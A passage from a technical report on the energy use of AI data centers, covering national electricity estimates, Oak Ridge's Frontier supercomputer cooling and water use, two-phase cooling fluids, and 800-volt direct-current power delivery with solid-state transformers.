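0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 kilowatts

If it is busy 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, the average is:

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5 kilowatts

Under the changed assumptions, the same machine uses 40% more electricity. When Smith and colleagues made similar changes to their assumptions about inference servers, their national estimate rose from 649 to 782 terawatt-hours with the same number of chips. They have little measured data to choose between the two estimates. Companies install enough servers for their busiest hours, so many servers may be partly idle the rest of the time. Some industry experts told the researchers that idle servers could draw half their maximum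 power, while a hardware architect at a chip company supported the original assumption of 20%.

That 20% came from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Oak Ridge could help in the same way by publishing how much power Lux draws when busy and idle, although a government supercomputer may not use power the way a commercial data center does.

Forecasts of how many AI chips will ship in 2030 have fallen by as much as half in recent market data, partly because each chip is becoming larger and more powerful. Berkeley's researchers also assume that all custom AI chips go to the United States, although Google, for example, runs some of its own abroad.

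Efficiency is even harder to predict. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are giving AI more demanding work, and making a video or having an agent carry out a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. EPRI noted in 2024 that data centers' electricity use stayed almost flat from 2010 to 2017 while computing grew, because large cloud facilities replaced small, wasteful ones. Berkeley's researchers expect computing to grow faster than efficiency improves this time, and the increases in electricity use since 2023 support them.

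Better data from the companies would settle some of these disputes, Eric Masanet, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told a House subcommittee on 24 February 2026. "Very few data-center operators disclose the energy and water use" of their sites, he said, according to FedScoop, so analysts "have to make assumptions". Apple and Meta publish electricity use for individual sites, according to the university's Bren School, but other big operators usually give totals for a region or the whole company. Those totals come out once a year and describe the previous year, when the equipment may have been quite different. Nondisclosure agreements with utilities and local governments often hide the details of new projects.

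Masanet argued that the government should collect and publish anonymized data on data centers, as it already does for factories and buildings. Many American operators already report detailed figures for their European sites under EU rules, so they know how. A bill in Congress would take a smaller step by having the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for reporting AI data centers' energy and water use. The House science committee approved the bill 34 to 1, according to E&E News' *House committee advances data center study bill*.

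## Cooling the chips

Oak Ridge cools Frontier mostly with warm water, and the machine's total overhead is only about 5% of the electricity its computing equipment uses. That percentage is about ten times as high at the average data center. This is good evidence that the laboratory can cool big computers well, but the work predates the institute, which seems to have announced no cooling results by early December 2026. Frontier has little overhead left to remove, so the institute's cooling research will matter mainly for less efficient buildings and for future chips that are harder to cool.

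### From the chip to the outside air

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, in a piece of silicon a few centimeters across. If the heat can't escape, the chip slows down within seconds to prevent damage and then shuts off. *ORNL Campus Sustainability and Decarbonization using Waste Heat Recovery* (Gao, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes three loops of liquid that carry the heat out of Frontier.

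In the first loop, coolant flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks with fine channels that sit on the processors, and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit. This unit is a cabinet with pumps and a heat exchanger, where heat passes between two liquids through thin metal walls that stop them from mixing. Keeping the liquids separate prevents dirt in the building's pipes from clogging the cold plates' channels. Frontier has 25 of these units, each serving three computer cabinets.

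The second loop carries the heat to a cooling plant, where larger heat exchangers pass it to the third loop. In that loop, water runs through four cooling towers on the roof while fans blow air through it. Some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it.

Pumps and fans use most of the electricity in a system like this. Many other data centers also run chillers, large refrigeration machines that make water colder than the weather allows. Chillers use far more electricity than pumps and fans. Nearly all the water loss happens in the towers, because the inner loops keep circulating the same water.

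### How much water a rack needs

One equation gives the flow:

Q = m·c·ΔT

Q is the heat to remove in kilowatts, m is the flow in kilograms per second, and ΔT is how many degrees Celsius the coolant warms up on its way through. The specific heat, c, is the energy that warms one kilogram by one degree, which for water is 4.19 kilojoules. If the water warms by 10°C, a 100-kilowatt rack needs:

m = 100 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 2.4 kilograms per second

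That is about 143 liters (38 gallons) a minute, roughly enough to fill a bathtub. The thousand racks in the 100-megawatt example need about 143,000 liters (38,000 gallons) a minute.

Air has about a quarter of water's specific heat and is far less dense. To remove the same amount of heat, fans would have to push about 8 cubic meters of air through the rack every second, about 3,500 times the volume of water required.

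Letting the water warm by 20°C instead of 10°C halves the flow needed to remove the same heat. The power needed to pump water through a given set of pipes rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so half the flow can take as little as an eighth of the pumping power. But the water leaves hotter, so the last chips it passes run hotter.

### Air, water, immersion and boiling

Data centers have four main ways to remove heat from chips. The ranges below for air and immersion are rules of thumb. The range for direct-to-chip water comes from dividing Frontier's peak heat by its 74 compute cabinets.

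| Method | How it works | Heat per rack or tank | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air | Fans blow cool air over metal fins on the chips | Up to about 30 kilowatts easily, 50 with effort | Hot spots, failed fans, warm air leaking back to the inlets |
| Direct-to-chip water | Water flows through cold plates on the processors | Over 300 kilowatts in Frontier | Leaks, corrosion, clogged channels, pump failure |
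| Single-phase immersion | Servers sit in a tank of liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, often an oil | Around 100 kilowatts | Messy repairs, damage to some plastics, slow flow past the hottest chips |
| Two-phase cooling | Liquid boils in a cold plate or in a tank around the server, and a condenser turns the vapor back to liquid | 100 kilowatts or more | Escaping vapor, dry patches on the chip, expensive fluid |

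Air cooling is still enough for most data centers. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found that operators' most common racks average about 11 kilowatts, and that only 24% of operators have any racks of 30 kilowatts or more. AI is raising the maximum power per rack, and some sites in the survey have racks above 100 kilowatts.

Boiling is attractive because a liquid absorbs a lot of heat as it turns to vapor, without getting any hotter. To remove 100 kilowatts, a fluid that absorbs 150 kilojoules per kilogram when it boils would need to flow at 100 ÷ 150, or about 0.67 kilograms per second, a little over a quarter of the water flow above. In practice the pumps have to deliver more than that to keep the surface wet. If the liquid boils away faster than fresh liquid arrives, a layer of vapor insulates the chip and its temperature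 jumps.

*Assessment of Cooling Strategies for High Compute Density Data Centers* (Narayanan, 2026) lists corrosion, erosion, leaks and cost as the considerations for water cooling besides energy. In the talk *So… You want to install an exscale supercomputer?*, Rogers, the laboratory's director of computing and facilities, describes a leak at Oak Ridge during preparations for Frontier. In a pressure test, a flawed weld failed at about 50 pounds per square inch, half of what the pipes were supposed to withstand, and several thousand gallons spilled onto the cooling plant's roof.

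### Why warmer water can replace chillers

Water at 32°C can cool a chip because the chip is much hotter. The water only has to be cool enough to keep the chip below its temperature limit.

A cooling tower can bring water down to a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature, which is the temperature a wet surface reaches when air blows over it. On a humid summer afternoon in Tennessee, the wet-bulb temperature is in the mid-20s Celsius. Towers alone can therefore supply 32°C water all year, but not 21°C water in July. A computer that needs 21°C water also needs chillers in summer, and one that needs 6°C water depends on them nearly all the time.

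Oak Ridge's last four leading supercomputers show the effect at one site and climate. The figures come from Rogers, except for Titan's water temperature, which comes from a slide deck by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2020).

| Computer | Peak power | How the heat leaves the cabinets | Supply water | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 7 MW | Air | Chilled | 1.4 |
| Titan | 9 MW | Air and refrigerant | Chilled, about 6°C | 1.29 |
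| Summit | 13 MW | Cold plates and air | 21°C, with some chilled water | 1.03–1.1 |
| Frontier | 29 MW | Cold plates | Up to 32°C | About 1.03 |

Most of the improvement came with Summit, which had cold plates and much warmer water than Titan. Raising the water temperature to 32°C for Frontier removed chilled water from the main loop. These PUE figures probably understate the total gain because they count the power used by server fans as computing power. Air-cooled servers need many fans, and Frontier's compute cabinets have none.

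Frontier still needs chillers to remove a small part of its heat. David Grant, the engineer responsible for its cooling, said in a 2021 interview by Gibson, in *Frontier*, that he expected about 3 megawatts at peak to go to the laboratory's chilled-water system. The label "no chilled water" applies only to the loop that serves the cold plates.

Future computers may not tolerate such warm water. *Providing Thermal Stability for an Exascale Supercomputer* (Grant, Bortot and colleagues, 2026) reports that processors use more power with each generation while the temperature allowed at their surface is falling. More heat therefore has to pass into the water across a smaller temperature difference. Unless cold plates improve, operators will have to supply colder water and bring back chillers. This is probably the best reason for Oak Ridge to keep working on cooling even though its overhead is already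 low.

### Frontier's measurements

Cold plates made by CoolIT cool Frontier's nodes. There are about 9,400 nodes, each with one general-purpose processor and four graphics processors, according to Gao and colleagues and HPCwire's *Enabling Exascale* (2022). Pumps send 2,400 to 6,000 gallons of water a minute through the machine. The computer can accept water at up to 32°C, but in 2022 the water was usually much cooler when it arrived, at 18.9°C on average. It returned at an average of 32.4°C.

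The published PUE figures differ somewhat. Rogers gives an annual value of 1.03. Gao and colleagues found monthly averages of 1.04 to 1.10 in 2022, when the laboratory was still bringing Frontier into service. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) reports that PUE stayed close to 1.05 for most of 2023. Load probably explains much of the difference. Pumps and fans need some power even when the computer is nearly idle, so PUE tends to rise as load falls. For example, an overhead of 0.5 megawatts gives a PUE of 1.05 at a load of 10 megawatts and 1.02 at 25.

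Sudden changes in load are harder to manage than the average load. Rogers shows Frontier's power draw changing by more than 10 megawatts in about five seconds during a benchmark run, while Grant and colleagues say the outer cooling loops take minutes to respond. Oak Ridge's controls therefore start extra cooling towers quickly when the load rises and shut them down slowly when it falls. This wastes a little energy but keeps the supply water at a steady temperature. AI training can also make many processors start and stop together, so commercial operators may find Oak Ridge's experience with load swings more useful than Frontier's PUE.

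Jadhav and Liu, of the University of Michigan-Dearborn, used a year of data released by Oak Ridge to look for waste in the cooling system. They trained a model to predict the power used by cooling and other support equipment from the computer's load, water temperatures and flows. They then added up the energy used above the prediction in each ten-minute interval. The excess was about 85 megawatt-hours for the year, and they calculated that slightly warmer water and slower flows could have saved up to 96% of it.

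The 85 megawatt-hours equal less than 2% of the overhead and may not be waste at all. The researchers counted the intervals above the prediction and set those below it to zero, so random errors in the model add up instead of canceling out. The model's average error was 0.026 megawatts. If half of that error came from intervals above the prediction, it would produce about 108 megawatt-hours over the roughly 8,300 hours of data. The study is better evidence that Oak Ridge already runs the plant well than that small adjustments would help. Rogers had similarly written that the mechanical system had reached "the point of diminishing returns".

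### Trading water for electricity

Frontier saves electricity partly by evaporating water from the city of Oak Ridge's drinking supply, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Achievements in Water Use Management*. Rogers estimates that Frontier uses 200,000 gallons a day, while *ThirstyFLOPS* (Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues, 2025) estimates 60 gallons a minute, or about 86,000 a day.

Both figures may be right for different loads. Evaporating a liter of water takes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat. At that rate, 60 gallons a minute removes 9 megawatts, the average waste heat that Jadhav and Liu found for 2023. Rogers's 200,000 gallons a day would remove about 21 megawatts if it all evaporated. That is close to the 18-megawatt average power in the same talk, since operators drain some of the water to stop minerals from building up.

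The 100-megawatt data center would evaporate almost a million gallons of water a day with the same kind of towers. Dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator, could avoid this, but they can't cool water below the outside air temperature. On hot days the operator would need either chillers or chips that can be cooled with hotter water.

Chillers use electricity, and many power plants evaporate water too. Jiang and colleagues combine the two kinds of water use in one equation:

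liters per kilowatt-hour of computing = WUE + PUE × EWF

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing. The energy water factor (EWF) is the liters that power plants use per kilowatt-hour they generate. If the EWF is 2, a building with cooling towers, a WUE of 1.5 and a PUE of 1.05 uses 1.5 + 1.05 × 2 = 3.6 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. A building with dry coolers and chillers, a WUE of zero and a PUE of 1.2 uses 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 liters. In this example, dry cooling uses a third less water but draws another 15 megawatts from the grid for 100 megawatts of computing. The better choice depends on whether water or power is scarcer in the area.

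Some companies do well on both water and energy efficiency. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 summary on energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, compares 13 large operators that publish both figures. Meta had the lowest combined values, followed by Amazon Web Services, which paid for the research. Companies that design their own servers and buildings can match them to each other, while data center landlords have to cool whatever equipment their tenants install. Seven of the 20 largest operators publish no figure for water efficiency.

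### Reusing Frontier's heat

Frontier produces plenty of heat, but its water returns at only 30°C to 38°C, and the heating systems in nearby laboratory buildings need water at 80°C to 90°C. Steam from a gas-fired plant a mile away heats that water. Gao and colleagues studied whether heat pumps could replace the steam. A heat pump uses electricity to move heat from a cooler place to a warmer one, as a refrigerator does. The Carrier model they chose delivers about 3.3 units of heat at 85°C for each unit of electricity when its source is at 35°C.

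| | Three connected buildings | Six buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps | 3 | 4 |
| Share of waste heat recovered | 18% | 31% |
| Cut in carbon dioxide | 858 tons a year | 1,483 tons a year |
| Saving in running costs | $120,000 a year | $210,000 a year |
| Payback time | 4.9 years | 3.7 years |

The payback times look optimistic. Three heat pumps at $200,000 each cost $600,000, and dividing that by the annual saving already gives about five years, which leaves nothing for pipes, electrical work and installation. The recovered shares also imply about 37,000 megawatt-hours of waste heat in 2022, but Gao and colleagues put Frontier's electricity use at about 100,000 megawatt-hours, nearly all of which must have become heat. The recovered heat would be about 7% and 11% of that electricity.

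The main limit on reusing Frontier's waste heat is demand. The three connected buildings need only 1 to 2 megawatts of heat, and Frontier gives off many times that, in summer as well as winter. A commercial data center in the countryside may have even fewer neighbors that can use its heat.

The heat pumps in this 2023 study were hypothetical. The laboratory later published the study's measurements in a journal, as *Energy dataset of Frontier supercomputer for waste heat recovery*, so other engineers can use them to test their own designs. Carrier, which makes the heat pump, is one of the institute's supporters.

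### Whether cooling takes 40% to 60% of the energy

In its launch release, the laboratory said cooling uses 40% to 60% of a data center's energy. Cooling's actual share can't exceed 1 − 1/PUE, which is the share used by all overhead, including losses in power equipment. The industry averages below are from Donnellan and colleagues, except the size-weighted average, which is from Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

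| | PUE | All overhead, share of total | Overhead for 100 MW of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, Rogers's annual figure | 1.03 | 3% | 3 MW |
| Frontier, most of 2023 | 1.05 | 5% | 5 MW |
| Efficient new sites | 1.3 | 23% | 30 MW |
| 2026 average, weighted by size | 1.36 | 26% | 36 MW |
| 2026 average per site | 1.52 | 34% | 52 MW |
| 2019 average per site | 1.67 | 40% | 67 MW |
| 2007 average per site | 2.50 | 60% | 150 MW |

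The upper end of the laboratory's range matches an average data center in 2007 only if cooling was all of its overhead. Even 40% is too high for today's average site. That lower figure is easier to defend if the fans inside servers count as cooling. If those fans use 10% of the servers' power, cooling and all other overhead at the average site come to about 41%. But that total includes power losses, and AI data centers with liquid cooling have far fewer fans.

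Oak Ridge's own cooling specialists Mikhaeel, Fricke and Nawaz give a lower range in *Swot Discussion (Strengths, Weaknesses, Opportunities, and Threats) of Data Center Cooling*. Citing the International Energy Agency, they put cooling at 7% to 30% of a data center's electricity. Nawaz appears in a photograph in the laboratory's launch release, so he was available to correct the release.

### The argument over boiling fluids

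*Transforming the Future of Data Center Cooling* (Blom, 2026) says that two-phase immersion can cut cooling energy by up to 90% compared with air and nearly eliminate water use. It also argues that ordinary liquid cooling is approaching its limits. Blom works at Chemours, which sells two-phase fluids.

The 90% may be achievable, but it isn't evidence that a data center needs boiling fluids, because Frontier comes close with water that never boils. Oak Ridge calculated in its 2020 slides that air-cooled computers at its site could do no better than a PUE of 1.4. Going from 1.4 to Frontier's 1.05 cuts the overhead by 88%. Two-phase systems save water only if the condenser runs hot enough to release its heat through dry coolers, and a hot enough water loop can use dry coolers too.

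Blom's point about limits is stronger. Water can remove over 300 kilowatts from a rack, as it does in Frontier's cabinets, but newer chips are difficult to cool because so much heat comes from each square centimeter. Boiling a fluid keeps the chip's surface at a more even temperature, which helps with hot spots. The fluids used also don't conduct electricity, so a leak is less likely to destroy a server.

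If a two-phase system outperforms water cooling, the gain will have to come mostly from the chips, because a building like Frontier's has only about 5% overhead to save. Cooler chips waste less electricity and can run faster. *MIT researchers use cooling platform for AI nuclear work* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Ferveret, a startup with a rival system called Adaptive Phase Cooling, says it can get up to 15% more computing from a server than existing direct-to-chip products. MIT researchers are now using the system, and their measurements would be more convincing than the company's figure.

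Cold plates for water are improving too. Nenad Miljkovic of the University of Illinois and his colleagues made copper plates that cool up to 32% better than conventional ones and cut the pressure needed to push liquid through by 68%, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Found an Innovative Way to Cut Data Center Energy Use*. Plates like these could let operators keep using warm water for another generation or two of chips. At the University of Maryland, a team led by Damena Agonafer is working on cooling that boils the liquid, using tiny pillars to spread it in a thin film over the chip, according to the university's *Research Team Led by Prof. Damena Agonafer Wins Best Paper Award* (2026).

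Most objections to cooling chips with boiling fluids concern the fluids themselves. They cost far more than water, and their vapor escapes through poor seals or when technicians open a tank. Many are also PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that persist in the environment for a very long time. 3M, which made the best-known fluids for two-phase immersion, announced in 2022 that it would stop making PFAS by the end of 2025. In 2023, five European countries proposed restricting nearly all PFAS. A data center may run for 20 years, so its owner has to consider whether the fluid will still be legal to sell.

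A fluid can count as PFAS under one definition but not another. Its climate impact is measured separately by global warming potential, which compares a gas's warming effect with that of the same weight of carbon dioxide. In slides for a cooling program, ARPA-E (2025), the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, required new coolants to have a potential below 10 and noted PFAS beside the requirement. Some newer fluids meet this limit because they break down quickly in air, but they can partly break down into another persistent fluorinated chemical.

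Companies are investing anyway. Mitsubishi Electric and the engineering firm Taikisha, which both own stakes in ZutaCore, agreed on 26 November 2026 to work together on two-phase cooling using ZutaCore's technology. They gave no power rating, PUE or dates, according to Voltgrid News' *Mitsubishi Electric, Taikisha Sign ZutaCore Two-Phase Cooling MoU* (2026).

### What the institute can test

Oak Ridge National Laboratory already has equipment for testing liquid cooling. The agenda for its February workshop listed a tour of "liquid cooling rigs" and "immersion tanks", but did not include their sizes or any results. It also listed a talk by Nawaz on two earlier workshops, one about refrigerants and the other, "TM4DC", presumably about thermal management for data centers.

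The rigs could help settle the argument over boiling fluids. Researchers could run the same AI server on warm water and then on a two-phase fluid, under the same workload and outdoor conditions, and publish the computing done per kilowatt-hour and the fluid lost over a year. Buyers now have to rely mostly on figures from companies that sell one system or the other. Since Chemours hopes to partner with the laboratory, the institute should publish the results whichever system performs better.

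## Delivering power inside the building

A conventional data center loses roughly 15% of its electricity between the utility line and the chips. Equipment makers are moving AI racks to 800-volt direct current, which could cut the loss to about 10%. Most of that saving comes from removing one piece of backup equipment, and some alternating-current buildings already operate without it. The stronger reason for 800 volts is that future racks will need more current than copper bars of a practical size can carry at today's voltage. Oak Ridge researches converters and circuit breakers for this change, but companies are leading it.

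### From the utility line to the chip

A large data center takes alternating current from the utility at medium voltage, often 34,500 volts in the United States. The electricity first passes through switchgear (cabinets of switches and circuit breakers), which operators use to isolate a fault or switch to backup generators. Switchgear loses very little power. A transformer then lowers the voltage to 480 volts, or 400 in Europe and Asia.

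Power then passes through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which runs the computers from batteries during an outage until the generators start. The common "double-conversion" type turns all the incoming alternating current into direct current, which can charge the batteries, and then turns it back into alternating current. Enclosed metal bars called busways carry the output to the racks. Power supplies in the racks convert it to direct current at about 50 volts, and converters on the circuit boards lower that to about 1 volt for the chips.

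*AI Load Dynamics* (2025) gives typical efficiencies for the transformer and the UPS. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues, 2026) gives full-load figures for the later stages, taken from the data sheets of commercial converters. The losses below are calculated for the 100-megawatt example data center from the middle of each range.

| Stage | What it converts | Efficiency | Loss |
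|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Medium voltage to 480 volts, both alternating | 98.5%–99.2% | 1.2 MW |
| Double-conversion UPS | Alternating to direct and back | 94%–96% | 5.3 MW |
| Rack power supply, first step | Alternating to 400 volts direct | 98.5% | 1.5 MW |
| Rack power supply, second step | 400 to about 50 volts, both direct | 98% | 2.0 MW |
| Circuit board converters | About 50 volts to 1 volt, both direct | 93.6% | 6.2 MW |

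Multiplying the stages gives the efficiency of the whole chain:

0.9885 × 0.95 × 0.985 × 0.98 × 0.936 ≈ 0.85

Before any cooling, the building takes 106.5 megawatts from the utility, and the chips receive about 90.

PUE captures less than half of this loss. It counts the 6.5 megawatts lost in the transformer and UPS as overhead, but treats the 9.7 megawatts lost in the racks as part of the IT load. An operator who installs better circuit board converters will pay less for electricity without improving the building's PUE. Moving a power supply out of the rack can even make PUE worse while total electricity use stays the same.

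The real efficiency is probably a little lower than 85%. The calculation leaves out cables, and many UPS units run at only 30% to 50% of their capacity, where they may not reach their rated efficiency. AI work also makes the load swing, which can lower efficiency. Joshi and colleagues calculated that 89.5% of the rack's electricity reaches the chip when the load jumps between 5 kilowatts and about 0.5 kilowatts every second, compared with 91.0% for a steady load with the same average. That swing is extreme, since chips in many computing centers still draw 60% to 70% of their peak power when they pause between training steps, according to *AI Load Dynamics*.

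Electricity lost inside the building also adds to the cooling bill, because it becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove. *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers* (2026) includes this effect in its equations. It also shows that, in a simple chain, raising any stage's efficiency by 1% saves about the same amount of electricity.

### Why higher voltage needs less copper

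Two equations explain the interest in higher voltage:

P = V·I

heat lost = I²·R

P is power in watts, V is voltage, I is current in amperes, and R is the resistance of the conductor in ohms. For a given power, raising the voltage lowers the current in proportion, and the heat falls with the square of the current. Suppose the copper bars in a rack have a resistance of 0.0001 ohms:

| | 54 volts | 800 volts |
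|---|---|---|
| Current, 100-kilowatt rack | 1,852 amperes | 125 amperes |
| Heat in the bars | 343 watts | 1.6 watts |
| Current, 1-megawatt rack | 18,519 amperes | 1,250 amperes |
| Heat in the bars | 34,300 watts | 156 watts |

At 800 volts the current is about 15 times lower and the heat about 220 times lower. An engineer would normally give up some of this reduction in heat to use less copper. Bars with a fifteenth of the copper have 15 times the resistance but still give off only a fifteenth of the original heat.

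The example's 100-kilowatt racks can run at 54 volts, since a few hundred watts of heat is a small loss. A megawatt rack is much harder to supply at that voltage. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, a review by Oak Ridge's power electronics researchers (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), calls it "extremely challenging" to design a rack's conductors for about 20,000 amperes. In its first 800-volt announcement, reprinted by AIwire (2025), NVIDIA said that the power supplies for a megawatt rack at 54 volts could fill 64 rack units, or over nine feet of height, leaving no room for computers.

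NVIDIA's figures for copper are inconsistent. The company says a megawatt rack at 54 volts needs up to 200 kilograms of copper bars. At that rate, the thousand racks in a one-gigawatt data center would need up to 200 metric tons. But in an early version of its announcement, reposted on its developer forum, NVIDIA said they could need "half a million tons".

NVIDIA also says that 800-volt direct current needs 45% less copper than 415-volt alternating current to carry the same power through the building, which is plausible. A three-phase alternating-current line, the usual kind in large buildings, carries √3 × 415 ≈ 719 watts per ampere over three conductors, or 240 watts each. An 800-volt direct-current line carries 800 watts per ampere over two conductors, or 400 watts each, so it needs about 40% less copper. With alternating current at 480 volts, the American standard, each conductor carries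 277 watts per ampere, and the saving falls to about 31%.

Going far above 800 volts would bring other problems. International electrical rules treat direct current above 1,500 volts as medium voltage. Converters near the chip also have to lower the voltage to about 1 volt, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that switching losses rise roughly with the cube of the voltage a semiconductor has to withstand.

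High current is unavoidable over the last few centimeters to the processor. A 5-kilowatt processor at 1 volt draws 5,000 amperes, so even 10 millionths of an ohm of resistance between converter and chip would waste 250 watts. Engineers are therefore moving the converters from beside the processor to directly beneath it, according to Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*. Skipping an intermediate voltage when stepping down from 800 volts can also save about 1% of the power and 26% of the area, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026).

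### What direct current removes

Batteries and chips both use direct current. If the busways carry it too, the building needs to convert from alternating current only once, in a large rectifier that replaces the small ones in the racks. The batteries connect to the 800-volt line, so the UPS no longer has to convert all the power twice.

The stage efficiencies above allow a comparison of several designs that deliver the same 90 megawatts to the chips. It assumes that 800-volt converters are as efficient as the ones Joshi and colleagues studied. The designs in the last two rows use a solid-state transformer, which replaces both the ordinary transformer and the rectifier.

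| Design | Grid to chip | Power from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating current, double-conversion UPS | 84.8% | 106.5 MW |
| Alternating current, more efficient UPS (97.5%) | 87.1% | 103.8 MW |
| Alternating current, batteries in the racks | 89.3% | 101.2 MW |
| 800 volts direct, ordinary transformer and rectifier | 89.3% | 101.2 MW |
| 800 volts direct, solid-state transformer at 96.5% | 88.5% | 102.1 MW |
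| 800 volts direct, solid-state transformer at 98% | 89.9% | 100.5 MW |

Compared with the first design, 800-volt direct current saves 5%. Converge Digest reports that NVIDIA projects the same figure. It also says the gains at gigawatt scale amount to "hundreds of megawatts", but 5% of a gigawatt is only 50 megawatts.

The saving from direct current disappears when the alternative is alternating current with batteries in the racks, because both designs make the same conversions in different places. Lee and colleagues cite a potential saving of about 10% from replacing the central UPS with batteries in the racks. That is more than a modern UPS loses at full load, so the figure probably applies to older or lightly loaded equipment. Direct current can still save a little through lower losses in the busways and more efficient large rectifiers, but an operator with an efficient building is unlikely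 to save as much as 5%.

### How a solid-state transformer works

An ordinary transformer has two coils of wire around an iron core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetizes the core back and forth, which produces a voltage in the second. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of the voltages. The size of the core depends on frequency:

V = 4.44·f·N·A·B

V is the coil's voltage, f the frequency, N the number of turns, A the core's cross-section, and B the peak magnetic field in the core. A has to be large at the grid's 60 cycles per second. At 20,000 cycles per second, it could in principle be over 300 times smaller, but core heating and the need for insulation limit the reduction.

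A solid-state transformer raises the frequency electronically. To produce 800 volts for a data center, it works in four steps:

1. Semiconductor switches turn the grid's alternating current into direct current.
2. More switches chop this into alternating current at a much higher frequency.
3. A small transformer changes the voltage and keeps the grid side electrically separate from the computers.
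4. A final set of switches turns the result into 800-volt direct current.

A single ordinary switch cannot withstand the grid's full voltage, so designers divide the voltage among identical modules. On a 13,200-volt line, each phase peaks at about 10,800 volts, so a design using 1,500-volt modules would need at least eight in series per phase. The modules' outputs connect in parallel, so their currents add. Smaller modules are not always better, because the transformer inside each one may still need enough insulation for the full grid voltage.

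Many designs use a circuit called a dual active bridge for steps 2 to 4. It controls power by timing, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center*, explain:

P = V₁·V₂·φ·(1 − φ/π) ÷ (2π·f·L)

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages on the two sides, adjusted for the ratio of turns, and L is the inductance between them. The phase shift φ, in radians, is how far the second side's switching lags behind the first side's. The converter transfers more power as the lag increases from zero to a quarter of a cycle. Making the second side switch first reverses the flow, so a data center's batteries could feed the grid.

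Xu and colleagues simulated a solid-state transformer using a month of measurements from a Chinese data center. It lost 1.9% of the energy, compared with 9.6% for a UPS system. This comparison exaggerates the advantage because their UPS system, with two inverters, two transformers and a rectifier, loses more than the transformer and UPS in the ordinary chain above, which lose about 6%. The 1.9% also comes from a simulation in which losses fell as the load rose, which the researchers suspect was due to their control settings.

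Efficiencies measured in hardware are more modest. Power Magazine's *Major Leap for Solid-State Transformers* reports that researchers at North Carolina State University measured a peak of about 98% for one module of their megawatt-class transformer. Idaho National Laboratory's *Solid State Transformers* reports that demonstration systems have exceeded 96.5%. An ordinary transformer and a good rectifier together reach about 97.4%, so the case for solid-state transformers depends more on their small size and precise control than on saving energy.

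### Where the batteries go

Data centers need to store energy for different lengths of time. NVIDIA's new power rack, which converts alternating current to 800-volt direct current beside the computers, does so for two of them. Each of its 18.3-kilowatt power supplies stores 1,200 joules, enough for about 0.07 seconds at full power, to smooth out rapid swings in the power that AI work draws. Four battery units also provide 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds, according to Huntington and Tu in *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 white paper from NVIDIA. That is only about 1.3 kilowatt-hours of energy.

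Backing up the whole 100-megawatt example takes 1.7 megawatt-hours of storage for a minute and 100 megawatt-hours for an hour. Batteries in the racks can cover the minute until generators start, and they respond quickly because they are close to the chips. An operator who wants to run for hours without the grid, or to support the grid on a hot afternoon, needs large containers of batteries outside. In a direct-current system, these containers can connect to the main 800-volt line, usually through a converter that limits the current they can feed into a fault.

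### The industry's move to 800 volts

NVIDIA announced its 800-volt plan in May 2025 and published a technical paper that October. It then wrote a joint paper with Google and Microsoft in March 2026. In July their working group at the Open Compute Project, which publishes shared hardware designs, released version 0.3 of a specification for solid-state transformers, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production*. Huntington and Tu describe several ways to install the system:

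| Equipment | Where it produces 800 volts | Capacity | NVIDIA's date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power rack | Beside the computer racks | About 660 kW | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power center | At the end of a row | Up to 2 MW | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
| Power block | Outside the data hall | About 4.8 MW | – |
| Next-generation power block | Outside, directly from 34,500 volts | About 10 MW or more | Toward 2029 |

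In the first version, the power rack sends 800 volts to the computer rack, where another power supply lowers it to 54 volts for the existing equipment. Only later racks will distribute 800 volts internally.

The limit on 54 volts also looks less strict than it did in 2025. NVIDIA said then that 54 volts runs into physical limits in racks above 200 kilowatts. It now plans to keep 54 volts for racks of 330 and then 570 kilowatts, with liquid cooling for the power equipment in the larger ones. Operators with ordinary racks, which average about 11 kilowatts, don't need to change. Huntington and Tu themselves expect alternating and direct current to coexist "for the foreseeable future".

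### Faults, safety rules and experience

Faults are harder to stop with direct current. Alternating current at 60 cycles per second falls to zero 120 times a second, which helps a circuit breaker put out the arc, or hot electrical discharge, that forms as its contacts separate. Direct current never falls to zero by itself, so an arc can keep burning across a loose connector.

Converters can limit how much current flows into a fault. Solid-state breakers use semiconductors to stop the current in under a millisecond, while a mechanical breaker may take 20 milliseconds. The energy that passes through depends on I²·t, where I is the current and t is how long it flows. At the same current, a breaker that acts in half a millisecond lets through a fortieth as much energy as one that takes 20 milliseconds. NVIDIA is developing solid-state breakers for 125 and 1,250 amperes, which at 800 volts match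 racks of 100 kilowatts and 1 megawatt. The larger one will probably need liquid cooling. Early installations will mostly use mechanical breakers because they are easier to buy and certify.

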